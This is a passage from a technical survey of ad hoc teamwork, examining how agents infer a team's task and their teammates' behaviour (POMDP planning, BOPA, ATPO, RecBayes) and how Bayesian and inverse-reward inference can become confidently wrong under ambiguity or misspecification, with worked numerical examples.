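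The online learning agent predicted its partner almost perfectly after about ten rounds. With a one-step memory, its average total loss was 1.50, compared with 1.51 for a version that knew the task, so knowing the task did not help it predict its partner. In this game, the experts for both tasks make the same predictions after the first round, so their relative weights stay the same from then on.

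The newcomer therefore coordinates with its partner without knowing whether they have the right roles. If it happens to start by buying the part that the failed program used to buy, the company earns $6 a round. If it starts with the other part, its partner adapts and the company earns $4. Melo and Sardinha report that the online learning agent was equally likely to settle on either part, which gives an average of about $500 over 100 rounds. The spread of its results, 112, supports this because it is close to the standard deviation of 100 that would result if half the games ended at $400 and half at $600. The POMDP agent's spread was only 36.

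The example shows that an agent can predict its teammates without having identified the task, because prediction can only distinguish tasks that lead to different behaviour. Researchers often treat the ability to predict teammates as a sign that an agent has understood the task, and Melo and Sardinha introduce their online method with this argument. In the example, the error costs a third of the profit, and the newcomer sees nothing that would reveal it. The same ambiguity affects attempts to infer rewards from behaviour more generally (see the section on confidence in the wrong task).

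### Where did the planner get its information?

According to Melo and Sardinha, the POMDP agent earns more because it tries early on to determine the task and steer its partner into the better arrangement. If the partner remembers one round, the agent can steer it by changing its own purchase, accepting a bad round, and waiting for the partner to switch. But the agent has to know the task to know which way to steer.

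With a one-step memory, it cannot learn this from the model that Melo and Sardinha describe. In the first round there is no history, so both experts give each of the four possible purchases a probability of 1/4. After that, both predict the same purchase with certainty. If the newcomer starts at even odds, its belief after any later round is

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

At even odds, no combination of purchases has an expected profit above $5. If the task is picked at random for each game, an agent that learns nothing can earn at most $500 on average in 100 rounds. The POMDP agent earned $571, and Melo and Sardinha do not explain how.

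If the partner remembers two rounds instead of one, the newcomer can tell the tasks apart from the partner's next purchase after buying a panel from B in one round and a motherboard from B in the next. If the monitor program has failed, a motherboard from B would have earned the partner 6 − 19 = −13 over those rounds, and a panel from B −19 + 4 = −15, so the partner buys the motherboard. If the desktop program has failed, these totals are reversed and it buys the panel. No other pair of purchases by the newcomer has this effect. However, the POMDP agent's profit was the same with one-step and two-step memory, so this test cannot explain its advantage.

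The worked example contains another discrepancy, which may be related. After the partner opens with a panel from A, Melo and Sardinha give a loss of 1 for the expert that assumes the monitor program has failed and 0.5 for the other expert, but their formula gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for both.

Losses of 1 and 0.5 would be correct if the experts expected the partner to open with the part it specialises in. A desktop specialist would never open with a panel, while a monitor specialist would choose a panel from A half the time. If the simulated partner behaved this way, its first purchase would reveal the task. A planner that used this information to steer its partner could earn $6 in each of the last 98 rounds, or $588, and would lose about $15 on average over the first two. The total of $573 is within $2 of the reported $571.

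Still, this is only a guess. Melo and Sardinha never mention such a rule, and the rule would contradict their statement that the online learning agent cannot identify the task for certain. The guess also doesn't explain why the total losses were about 1.5 with a one-step memory, even though only the first purchase should be hard to predict.

Luck is another possible explanation. The worked example assumes that the desktop program has failed, and Melo and Sardinha do not say whether the simulations assumed this too. When both tasks are equally likely, the best opening is to buy a motherboard from A, because it costs the least if the partner also buys a motherboard. An agent that always did this would earn about $587 without learning anything if the desktop program had failed in every game, but less than $400 with the other task.

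Neither explanation accounts for the agent that knew the task and still earned only $523. Melo and Sardinha attribute this to its discount factor of 0.95, which they say gives early profits too much weight for steering the partner to be worth the initial loss. But with a one-step memory, steering is worth it, because switching to the right part costs $20 to $26 in one round and then earns an extra $2 in every later round, which is worth 2 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = $38 after discounting. The agent could also avoid most of this cost by opening with the right part, since its partner would respond in the second round. It should therefore have earned over $580.

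The theory behind the POMDP method has a related problem. Melo and Sardinha state that the method's average regret per round, measured against an agent that knows the task from the start, approaches zero if the newcomer initially gives the true task a nonzero probability. But in the game with a one-step memory, an agent that stays at even odds and settles into the wrong role keeps earning $2 less per round than an informed one. They assume in their proof that every history an informed agent might produce is also possible for an uninformed one. This assumption holds for the partner's actions but can fail for the newcomer's own, since an agent that knows the monitor program has failed may buy panels where an uninformed one never would.

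These problems weaken the evidence that planning let the agent identify the task in this game, but they don't affect the conclusion about prediction, which follows from the payoff matrices alone. A planner can weigh the downsides of an informative action against its benefits, as the section on acting before the task is known describes, but it can only learn the task if some available action leads to different observations under different tasks.

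### Larger games

Melo and Sardinha tested how the methods scale on randomly generated payoff matrices, with each entry between −300 and 500 and a two-step memory. They varied one quantity at a time:

- With two players and two actions each, they increased the number of possible tasks from 5 to 50. Neither method showed a clear decline, and the planning time for the POMDP grew only moderately.
- With two players and five tasks, they increased the number of actions per player from 2 to 50. The POMDP became too slow to solve beyond four actions, while online learning ran throughout.
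- With two actions per player and five tasks, they increased the number of players from 2 to 20. Here the POMDP was practical only up to five.

The POMDP agent usually did slightly better where both methods could run. Whether both can run depends mainly on the number of possible histories. Two players with four actions each have 256 possible two-step histories, but with fifty actions each they have 6.25 million.

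With only two actions per player, the newcomer usually can't identify one task among fifty, and the results for 50 tasks aren't evidence that it can. Once the game is under way, a teammate with a two-step memory responds to only three cases: the newcomer played its first action twice, its second action twice, or each of them once. The response to the mixed case depends on the sum of the payoffs in the other two, so if both of those call for the same action, the mixed case does as well. This leaves only six possible patterns of behaviour across the fifty tasks. The newcomer may find the right pattern and respond well to it while many tasks remain possible.

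The scaling test with more players is also easier than it sounds, because the newcomer treats all its teammates as one player. The teammates are therefore already coordinated with each other, and the newcomer only has to fit in with the group. A real team of strangers would not already be coordinated.

Later methods can handle much larger problems. *RecBayes* replaces planning over complete histories with a neural network that learns to recognise known teams and tasks from past interactions. It worked in environments with up to nearly a million states.

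### Catching the prey in the right position

The last experiment uses a version of the pursuit game in which actions have lasting effects. Two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges connect. To catch it, they must stand on either side of it in one particular arrangement. There are four possible arrangements, and only the newcomer's partner knows which one is required.

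The value of a move in this game depends on where everyone is, so Melo and Sardinha construct a separate payoff matrix for every combination of positions. Each entry is the total future reward the predators can expect if they make a particular pair of moves now and play optimally afterwards. Each of the four tasks has its own set of matrices, so the online learning method can work as before, with one expert per task.

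The experiments compared the online learning agent with a reinforcement learner and with an agent that knew the task and used Barrett and colleagues' method, which keeps a library of teammate models. As expected, the agent that knew the task earned the most. The online learning agent took longer on average to catch the prey, but the difference was under 15 steps and not statistically significant. The reinforcement learner did considerably worse than both.

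Many of the partner's moves in this game give little evidence about the task, since it has to approach the prey whatever the task is. The useful evidence tends to come near the end, when the partner takes up its final position. The newcomer can still help before then, because approaching the prey is useful under all four tasks. In the computer company, it can't help in this way while it waits for evidence, since it must buy one part or the other from the first round.

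Melo and Sardinha did not run the POMDP agent in the pursuit game. They also let the newcomer see everyone's position, which a robot in a real building often could not do.

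## How is the task inferred when much of the situation is hidden?

A robot may be unable to see a teammate in another room, its sensors may miss things, and it may be unsure even of its own position. Since 2021, one group of researchers has developed methods that require less and less information. Ribeiro's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Ad Hoc Teamwork in Realistic Environments*, presents them as a series. BOPA does not require observing teammates' actions, ATPO does not require observing the full situation either, and a third method, which the thesis calls ATLPO, works in very large environments. ATLPO appears to be an earlier name for RecBayes, since both come in the same two versions and were tested on the same two games.

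### Working out actions from their effects

Ribeiro and colleagues describe BOPA (Bayesian Online Prediction for Ad hoc teamwork), which has a library of possible tasks and teammates. Each entry specifies how the situation tends to change when a particular teammate works on a particular task. The agent computes a policy for each entry in advance and uses these policies to decide how to help. At every step, it sees the whole situation but not what its teammate did. It calculates how probable the latest change would be under each entry, given its own action, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which entry is correct.

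BOPA sees how the situation changes but not what the teammate does, so it has to consider every action the teammate might have taken. Suppose a teammate stands in a doorway, and its attempts to move fail 20% of the time. Under task A it would walk on, and under task B it would wait. The probability that it is still there one step later is 0.2 under A and 1 under B, so if it is, a belief that started at 50% for each task becomes 1 ÷ 1.2 = 83% for B. If the teammate had actually tried to walk and failed, an agent that could see the attempt would have known the task was A. When moves rarely fail, the change usually reveals the action, and BOPA loses little by not seeing it. BOPA has a bigger problem when the teammate leaves the room, because it then has no change to evaluate.

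### One belief about the situation for every task

ATPO (Ad hoc Teamwork for Partially Observable environments) is designed for tasks where much of the situation is hidden. Each entry in its library is a POMDP that describes the task, the teammate's behaviour and the agent's own unreliable sensors. The agent solves every POMDP in advance with Perseus, the approximate planner from the computer-parts game. Once it joins the team, it knows only its own actions and what it observed after each one.

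The agent keeps a belief about which task is the true one. For each task, it also keeps a separate belief about the current situation, on the assumption that this is the task. After taking action a and observing z, it updates its belief in task k:

p′(k) = p(k) × Σ b_k(x) × P_k(y | x, a) × O_k(z | y, a) ÷ ρ,

where the sum runs over all situations x before the action and y after it. Here p(k) is the old belief in the task, and b_k(x) is the probability that the situation was x if the task is k. P_k is the probability that x then turns into y, which takes the teammate's likely action into account, and O_k is the probability of observing z in y. Dividing by ρ makes the new beliefs add up to 1. In words, the agent predicts for each task what it should see next, then shifts its belief towards the tasks that gave what it did see a high probability. The published formula has one more factor, the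 probability that the agent chose a, but this is the same for every task and cancels out.

In an invented example, a robot holds beliefs about both the team's task and its teammate's location. It sees only the neighbouring cell and overlooks a teammate there 20% of the time. The teammate should be in that cell by now with probability 0.5 if the task is A and 0.1 if it is B. The robot considers both tasks equally likely, looks, and sees nobody. The probability of seeing nobody is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 under A and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 under B, so the belief in B rises to 0.92 ÷ 1.52 = 61%. Seeing the teammate would have been stronger evidence, raising the belief in A to 83%. The robot also updates its belief about the teammate's location. If the task is A, the probability that the teammate is in the cell and was overlooked is 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 17%, down from a 50% chance of being there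 before the robot looked.

In 2022, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BOPA on hidden situations by having it treat the most probable situation as the real one. It took longer to finish than ATPO, and its performance fell more as they increased the noise, because it did not account for possibilities like the 17% above.

To choose an action, ATPO mixes the stored policies according to its belief:

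P(action) = Σ p(k) × π_k(action | b_k),

where π_k is the policy for task k. This amounts to drawing a task at random at every step, with its current belief as the probability, and doing what that task's policy recommends. A later section compares this rule with others.

Ribeiro and colleagues also derive a bound on ATPO's total loss, meaning the future reward that its actions forfeit under the true task. However, two terms of the bound rely on different values of a constant that should be the same in both. With one value throughout, the bound for T steps becomes

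total loss ≤ √(T ÷ 2) × (Σ −ln p(true task) + R² ÷ (1 − γ)²),

where the sum runs over the steps, R is the largest reward and γ the discount factor. This still implies that the average loss per step approaches zero if the agent identifies the task quickly enough. But with the values of their gridworld (T = 50, R = 100 and γ = 0.95), the last term alone contributes 20 million, a hundred times the largest total loss that their own assumptions allow. The case for ATPO therefore rests on the experiments.

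### When does inferring the task help?

In the main test, from 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues count 70 models in 11 domains, though the library sizes they list add up to 68. Nine of the domains are similar, in that two agents have to reach certain positions on a grid, such as the goal cells of an open gridworld, the exits of a building, or opposite sides of a prey. The other two are an abandoned power plant, where a robot helps a simulated person either explore or clean up, and Overcooked, a cooking game.

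Each agent had 32 trials per domain, each with a model drawn at random from the library. The team scores 100 for finishing and loses 1 for every step before that. The "informed" agent in the table knows the task and the teammate's behaviour but has the same limited view as ATPO. The random picker has ATPO's library but follows a randomly chosen policy at every step, so it behaves like ATPO without any learning.

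| Domain | What varies | Models | Informed agent | ATPO | Random picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | task and teammate | 8 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 35.3 |
| Gridworld | task | up to 32 | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 |
| Pursuit | task | 4 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 47.6 |
| Pentagon map | task | 3 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 53.3 |
| ISR map | task | 3 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| CIT map | task | 3 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Pursuit | teammate | 2 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 |
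| Power plant | task | 2 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 93.8 |
| MIT map | task | 3 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| NTU map | task | 4 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| Overcooked | teammate | 4 | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 |

In the gridworld, inferring the task makes the team much more likely to finish. The agents have 50 steps to occupy two goal cells, and the task determines which cells those are. ATPO's scores vary too little for it to have failed even once, while the random picker's average and spread suggest that it failed in about three trials out of ten. ATPO still needed about 13 steps, compared with about 7 for the agent that knew the task, so not knowing the task roughly doubled the time. This difference looks small when expressed as scores, 86.5 for ATPO and 93.4 for the informed agent.

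The random picker did as well as ATPO on the NTU and MIT maps, but probably for different reasons. NTU is so small that an agent moving at random scores 88, so almost any policy works. On the MIT map, random movement scores −71, so the agent needs a sensible policy. Switching between the three stored policies at every step doesn't lower the score there, so they must usually produce equally good moves. An agent on this map can therefore help without knowing the task, much as Melo and Sardinha's predator could approach the prey before it knew the final arrangement.

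In Overcooked, the random picker's small lead is not meaningful, because individual scores had a standard deviation of about 65. With 32 trials each, even the informed agent's 14-point lead could be chance. The game is also an odd test of this method, because the kitchen is fully visible and the task is always to make soup. Only the cook varies, and one of the four possible cooks acts at random.

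The three versions of pursuit suggest that knowing the task matters more than knowing the teammate's style. The random picker scores 5 points below ATPO when only the style varies and 35 below when only the task varies. Part of this difference comes from the size of the library, though, because the random picker is right half the time with two entries and a quarter of the time with four. It is also a weak baseline because it keeps turning around when two policies lead in opposite directions, whereas an agent that picked one policy at the start and kept to it would at least reach a destination. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test such an agent, so it isn't clear how much of ATPO's lead comes from identifying the task and how much from no longer switching between policies.

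On average, the true task became the most probable one after 5 steps, and ATPO gave it a probability of about 70% after 10 steps and 90% after 20. In most domains, however, the average trial ended before step 20, so ATPO gave much of its help while still uncertain about the task. Because these are averages, the 70% could mean that ATPO was moderately confident in every trial, or that it was certain every time but wrong in three trials out of ten.

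### Two kinds of ignorance together

The same experiments allow a comparison that Ribeiro and colleagues do not draw out. BOPA could see the full situation this time, so it lacked only the task. The informed agent knew the task but could not see the full situation, and ATPO lacked both kinds of information. The table shows how many fewer points each scored than an agent that knew everything.

| Domain | Situation hidden (informed agent) | Task unknown (BOPA) | Both (ATPO) |
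|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| ISR map | 1.3 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| CIT map | 1.1 | 1.3 | 10.6 |

Either handicap alone adds a step or two, but the two together add nine to eleven, probably because knowing either the task or its own position helps the agent infer the other. In the gridworld, the agent cannot observe its own position. If it sees its teammate on the left, it can't tell much about where the teammate is going unless it knows where on the map they both are. An agent that already knows the task can use the sighting to work out its position, but ATPO has to infer both at once.

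### What a larger library costs

Each model added to the library gives the agent another explanation to rule out. Ribeiro and colleagues increased the gridworld library from 2 models to 32 and ran 32 trials at each size. Performance declined slightly but stayed above 70% on a scale from random movement (0%) to an agent that knows everything (100%). However, an agent can score 70% on this scale and still be much slower, taking 31 steps instead of 4.

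The computing demands are greater. Perseus took an average of 41 minutes per model for the gridworld and almost 12 hours per model for the CIT map, which has 4,831 possible situations. It does this work before the agent meets its team but must repeat it for every entry, so 32 gridworld models take about 22 hours if they run one after another. During the task, the agent must also update a separate belief about the situation for each entry.

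Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the computation their approach needs grows linearly with the number of possible tasks and teammates, whereas the computation for an older approach, the interactive POMDP, grows exponentially with the number of possible teammates. But their approach needs a separate model for each pair of task and teammate. The version of pursuit with four tasks and two teammate styles therefore needs eight models, which take about three hours each to prepare, or a full day in total. Somebody also has to write every model by hand, including the probability of each observation in each situation.

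### Learning to recognise the task from experience

RecBayes replaces the handwritten models with a neural network. Before it joins an unknown team, the agent practises with every combination of team and task it might meet. It learns a policy for each by reinforcement learning and records its own actions and observations. The network then learns to identify which combination a recording came from. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it processes a recording step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Once the agent joins a team, the network takes in the agent's latest action and observation and returns a probability for every known combination. The agent mixes its policies according to these probabilities, as ATPO does.

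The agent therefore never needs to see the full situation or its teammates' actions, even during practice, and nobody has to describe the environment to it. The network learns to approximate the result of the sum in ATPO's formula instead of calculating it. However, the agent needs to practise with every team and task, and to receive a reward signal while it does, which is demanding for an agent meant to help strangers.

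The network could also learn to recognise a task partly by how *the agent itself* behaves, because the training recordings for each task include the actions of an agent that was already learning the right policy for it. If the agent later acts on a wrong guess, the network might treat that action as further evidence for the guess. ATPO avoids this problem because the probability of the agent's own choice cancels out in its formula. *RecBayes* does not test for this effect, though its network identified the true combination by the end in all the reported settings.

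The tests used two games on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 grids, where the agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. In level-based foraging, agents gather apples together, and in predator-prey, they surround prey. The "task" is a rule about who may approach from which direction, and the "team" is one of three styles of movement. Each cell in the table gives the average number of steps to finish, first for an agent told the task and team, then for RecBayes. Model-free policies come from trial and error alone, while model-based ones also learn to predict the environment.

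| Game, grid and type of policy | Only task unknown | Only team unknown | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 × 7, model-free | 7.6 / 13.0 | 7.7 / 8.9 | 7.6 / 12.0 |
| Foraging, 7 × 7, model-based | 8.1 / 15.4 | 7.3 / 10.2 | 7.7 / 14.1 |
| Predator-prey, 7 × 7, model-free | 11.2 / 21.4 | 10.2 / 10.7 | 10.7 / 16.8 |
| Predator-prey, 7 × 7, model-based | 9.8 / 17.3 | 10.1 / 10.6 | 10.0 / 15.7 |
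| Foraging, 10 × 10, model-free | 33.7 / 66.5 | 15.7 / 19.3 | 26.7 / 37.4 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10, model-based | 21.5 / 33.9 | 15.2 / 25.9 | 18.8 / 35.5 |
| Predator-prey, 10 × 10, model-free | 17.5 / 78.7 | 31.8 / 32.7 | 25.0 / 26.3 |
| Predator-prey, 10 × 10, model-based | 16.3 / 59.4 | 20.2 / 18.8 | 17.9 / 34.4 |

In most rows, an unknown team slows the agent only slightly, but an unknown task makes it take 1.6 to 4.5 times as long, even though the network identified tasks faster and with more confidence than teams. The 2026 version of *RecBayes* attributes this to the first few steps, when doubt about the task leads more directly to bad actions than doubt about the team. This agrees with the pursuit results for ATPO. The largest averages are unreliable, however. The average of 78.7 steps has a standard deviation of 186, so a few very long trials probably account for much of it.

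Both versions of the paper report the same results, with 10 of the 12 model-free cases and 11 of the 12 model-based ones classed as near-optimal. The threshold is 90% on a scale from a random policy to an original team member. Because the random policy takes hundreds of steps, an agent can be much slower than the original member and still score highly. In the smaller foraging game with an unknown task, the model-based agent scores 96% despite taking more than twice as long as the original member. The experiments didn't include ATPO or BOPA, even on a small grid where either could run, so they don't show how much less accurate a learned network is than the exact calculation.

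### When the agent doesn't know the language either

Teammates often talk to each other, which could help a newcomer who understood them. *Collaboration in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Grizou, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) presents an agent that jointly infers the team's task, its own role and the meaning of its teammates' messages. The agent considers every action that could explain a teammate's change of position, as BOPA did five years later.

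Their test is a version of the pursuit game in which four predators on a 7 × 7 grid must trap the prey on one particular cell, with each predator responsible for one side of it. A predator sees the prey only from one or two steps away, and then announces the prey's position to the others. Each team has its own word for every cell, and some teams give positions relative to the speaker. The newcomer replaces one predator. It can see where the other predators are, but doesn't know the target cell, which side it is responsible for, or what the team's words mean.

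The newcomer considers 10 tasks, 10 assignments of roles and 10 languages, or 1,000 combinations. It tests each combination partly by how well it predicts the teammates' movements and partly by whether their messages make sense. If two predators announce the prey's position at the same time, their words should refer to the same cell. A language in which one word means the top left corner and the other means the bottom right is probably wrong. Once the newcomer understands the messages, it can tell where the prey is, which makes the teammates' movements better evidence of the task. The newcomer chooses actions by mixing policies, as ATPO does.

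Grizou and colleagues ran 1,000 games of 200 steps with 20% noise in movements and messages. When everyone could see the prey and nobody needed to talk, the team caught it about as often with the newcomer as with the original member. With limited sight, the team with the newcomer did slightly worse than the full team, but about as well as a team in which one original member understood messages but never sent any. The newcomer never sends messages either, because a message in the wrong language could mislead its teammates. Its silence seems to explain most of the gap with the full team.

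The newcomer ruled out most combinations within 20 steps, but the calculations before that were slow, and Grizou and colleagues consider the computation required for so many hypotheses the main obstacle to going further. The agent also had only ten candidate languages to consider. There are about 6 × 10⁶² ways to assign 49 words to 49 cells, so it could not have learned the language this way without being given a few candidates. Candidates picked at random also differ in nearly every word, which makes the wrong ones easy to spot.

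### The true answer was always on the list

In each of the 2023 trials, Ribeiro and colleagues drew the real model from ATPO's own library, so the library contained the right task, the teammate's exact behaviour and the sensors' error rate. BOPA had the same advantage in those trials. The 2022 formulation also assumes that the team's task is one the agent knows, and Grizou and colleagues picked the team's real configuration from the newcomer's 1,000 hypotheses. RecBayes was tested only with teams and tasks it had trained on. The 2026 version of *RecBayes* acknowledges this limitation and adds that people do not come from a finite set of known types.

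Trials with people, such as HOTSPOT's, relax only the assumption about the teammate, since a person is unlikely to match any stored policy exactly. When the true model is on the list and the other models predict different observations, Bayes' rule should produce near-certainty by the end of a trial. The high final beliefs therefore show that the methods can distinguish the listed tasks, but not how they would behave if the team were doing an unlisted task, which the next section covers.

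## How does an agent become confident in the wrong task?

The methods described so far did well partly because the true task was always among the agent's hypotheses and the teammates mostly behaved as the agent assumed. If either condition fails, the agent can become almost certain of a task that nobody is doing.

Ambiguity is a milder problem. It arises when several hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so that no amount of watching can separate them.

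### One behaviour, many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour. They identified a basic difficulty, that the same behaviour can be optimal for many reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything. All behaviour is optimal under that reward, so it is always a possible answer.

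The task is harder to infer if the teammate may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behaviour by a reward function together with a *planner*, meaning whatever turns the reward function into actions, including biases and mistakes. Suppose a teammate carries every box to the left-hand shelf. It may want the boxes there and plan well, want them anywhere else and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and carry boxes to the left out of habit. All three explanations predict every trip correctly, but the first two call for opposite kinds of help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

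Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. If a short program describes a sensible pair of planner and reward, adding two minus signs gives a program of about the same length that describes the pair with both reversed. The explanation from habit is even shorter, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that the sensible pair would be the shortest in some contrived languages. They still conclude that an observer has to assume something about people's rationality that it cannot learn from watching them.

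Designers of ad hoc agents assume that teammates are trying to do their task, so no hypothesis includes a teammate who works against it. But an agent can still mistake a teammate's error for part of the task. If a cook burns the onions, either the recipe calls for burnt onions or the cook made a mistake. An agent whose teammate model doesn't allow for mistakes has to conclude that the recipe calls for burnt onions.

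### When is ambiguity harmless?

A task is *identifiable* if enough observation would distinguish it from every other task the agent considers. If the agent would always expect the same observations under two tasks, it keeps its initial odds between them.

This does no harm if the tasks call for the same help. For instance, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which action is best. The scale does matter if the agent has to weigh the team's reward against something else, such as its own battery use. Ambiguity is also fairly safe if the agent starts at even odds and stays there, because its beliefs still reflect its uncertainty. In the computer-parts game, ambiguity cost the company $2 a round but did not make the agent confident.

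A lopsided prior is more dangerous when there is no good reason for it. An agent that starts with 90% on one task and never sees relevant evidence will still act as if it were 90% sure. A prior can matter even when evidence soon overrides it. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) had an agent play 78 simple two-player games with a list of ten possible behaviours for the other player, one of which was correct. They compared ten ways of setting the prior. The agent often identified the true behaviour within three to five rounds, but the prior could still affect its long-run payoffs. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to those moves, which changed the course of the game. Planning far enough ahead could undo the effect, but planning only somewhat further ahead sometimes made it larger.

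### Settling on the closest wrong answer

*Misspecification* means that none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Their probabilities must still add up to 100%, so as the agent rules some out, its belief in the rest has to rise.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the belief eventually concentrates on a particular subset of the hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, state which ones: those with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This is a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts what really happens:

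D(task) = Σ q(x) × ln(q(x) ÷ p(x | task)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations x, q(x) is the real probability of x, and p(x | task) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. D is 0 if the predictions are exactly right and grows as they get worse.

Suppose an agent considers only two tasks. A teammate doing task A moves left with probability 0.6, and one doing task B with probability 0.4. The team is really doing a third task, under which the teammate moves left with probability 0.55. Then

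D(A) = 0.55 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.6) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.4) = 0.005

D(B) = 0.55 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.4) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.6) = 0.046.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, show how this difference drives the belief. If the agent starts at even odds, its belief in A after n typical moves is about

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−n × (D(B) − D(A)))).

After 100 moves, 55 to the left and 45 to the right, the probability of A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4.05)) = 98%. Counting moves gives the same answer. Each move to the left multiplies the odds for A by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each move to the right divides them by 1.5. With 10 more moves to the left than to the right, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1.

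These are typical moves, but chance can change the result. In about 13% of runs, the teammate would move right more often than left in the first 100 moves, and the agent would favour B. With more observations, the agent becomes almost certain of A, with odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 after 1,000 typical moves.

The 98% only compares A with B and doesn't measure how well A fits. If the teammate had moved left 95 times out of 100, A would fit much worse, because it predicts about 60. Yet the odds for A would be 1.5^90, or about 7 × 10^15 to 1. The agent would be far more confident in A despite the worse fit, because B would fit even less well. A good fit doesn't guarantee useful help either, because task A may predict the teammate's moves quite well while needing the boxes in a different room from the real task.

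Berk showed with his own example that the belief may never settle if two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. If the teammate moves left half the time and right the other half, the evidence favours neither task on average, but the lead of one direction over the other drifts at random, and the odds drift with it. After 100 moves, the agent would be more than 90% sure of one task or the other in about 62% of runs. Chance alone would determine which task, and the belief could later reverse.

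### How bad is a wrong teammate model?

An agent can settle on the wrong task even when the true one is among its candidates, if it has the wrong model of its teammate. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a small grid. A person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away to consider. An observer who assumes that people are nearly rational (a softmax rule with β = 10) concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. In simulated driving and randomly generated problems, applying this near-rational model to every kind of person impaired inference far more than irrationality that the observer knew about.

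The observer can also be wrong about what the person was able to choose. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this wrongly infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot mistakes the best option the person could choose for the worst one available, and updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

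Theoretical results are mixed on how common such disasters are. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small, deliberately constructed bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, this error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises work by Skalse and Abate as showing that assuming a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward. These results seem compatible, since an incorrect reward can still be close to the correct one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several common models tolerate, and concludes that eliminating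 either ambiguity or misspecification is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when people don't follow the assumed decision model, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be theirs. With plenty of data, an agent can calculate this reward very precisely even if the decision model is wrong, so its output may not reveal the error.

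### Expecting too few mistakes

An agent that sets the rationality parameter too high treats each action as stronger evidence than it is. In the corridor, this made the agent overconfident in a correct guess, but it can also make an agent confident in the wrong task.

Suppose a worker is collecting parts for one of two orders. The first needs red parts, so a red part is worth 2 more than a blue one, and the second accepts either colour. The worker is filling the first order but is in a hurry. With β = 0.5, the softmax rule gives a 73% chance of picking red each time. The robot helping them assumes β = 2, which would make the chance 98%. For the second order, the chance is 50% whatever β is.

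In ten typical picks, the worker takes seven red parts and three blue. The robot considers each blue part a 1-in-56 event under the first order, and three of them outweigh the seven red ones:

odds for the first order = (0.98 ÷ 0.5)^7 × (0.018 ÷ 0.5)^3 = 0.005.

The robot is therefore 99.5% sure that colour doesn't matter, and may start fetching blue parts. With the correct β, the same ten picks would give the first order a probability of 69%. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the worker keeps making mistakes at the same rate and the robot keeps treating them as evidence against the true order.

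A wrong β would do less damage if the robot could adjust the reward as well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that softmax behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward. A person whose β differs from the assumed one therefore looks like someone with the assumed β and a rescaled reward. For small mismatches, the resulting loss is small because it grows with the square of the mismatch. In the example, a robot that could estimate the value of a red part would conclude that it is worth 0.5 more than a blue one instead of 2, but would still rank red above blue. The robot goes wrong because it can consider only differences of 2 and 0, and with β = 2 the worker's behaviour is closer to what a difference of 0 predicts.

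The way the designer lists the actions can also distort the evidence. If a good action is worth 1 more than a bad one and β = 1, the softmax rule gives the good one a probability of 73%. But if the designer lists three versions of the bad action, such as placing the same block at three different angles, that probability drops to 48%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) avoids this problem in a block-building task by treating actions with equivalent effects as a single action.

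### Counting one decision several times

An agent using Bayes' rule can multiply the probabilities of separate observations only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. People often make one decision and carry it out over many steps, so those steps are not independent.

Suppose tasks A and B are equally common, and a teammate reaches a fork. It takes the north path with probability 0.6 if the task is A and 0.4 if it is B, then walks ten steps along the path it chose. If it goes north, the agent watching it should raise its belief in A from 50% to 60%, because the teammate has made only one decision. An agent that treats every step as a new decision with the same probabilities multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and becomes 98% sure of A. It will be wrong about 40% of the time when it is this confident.

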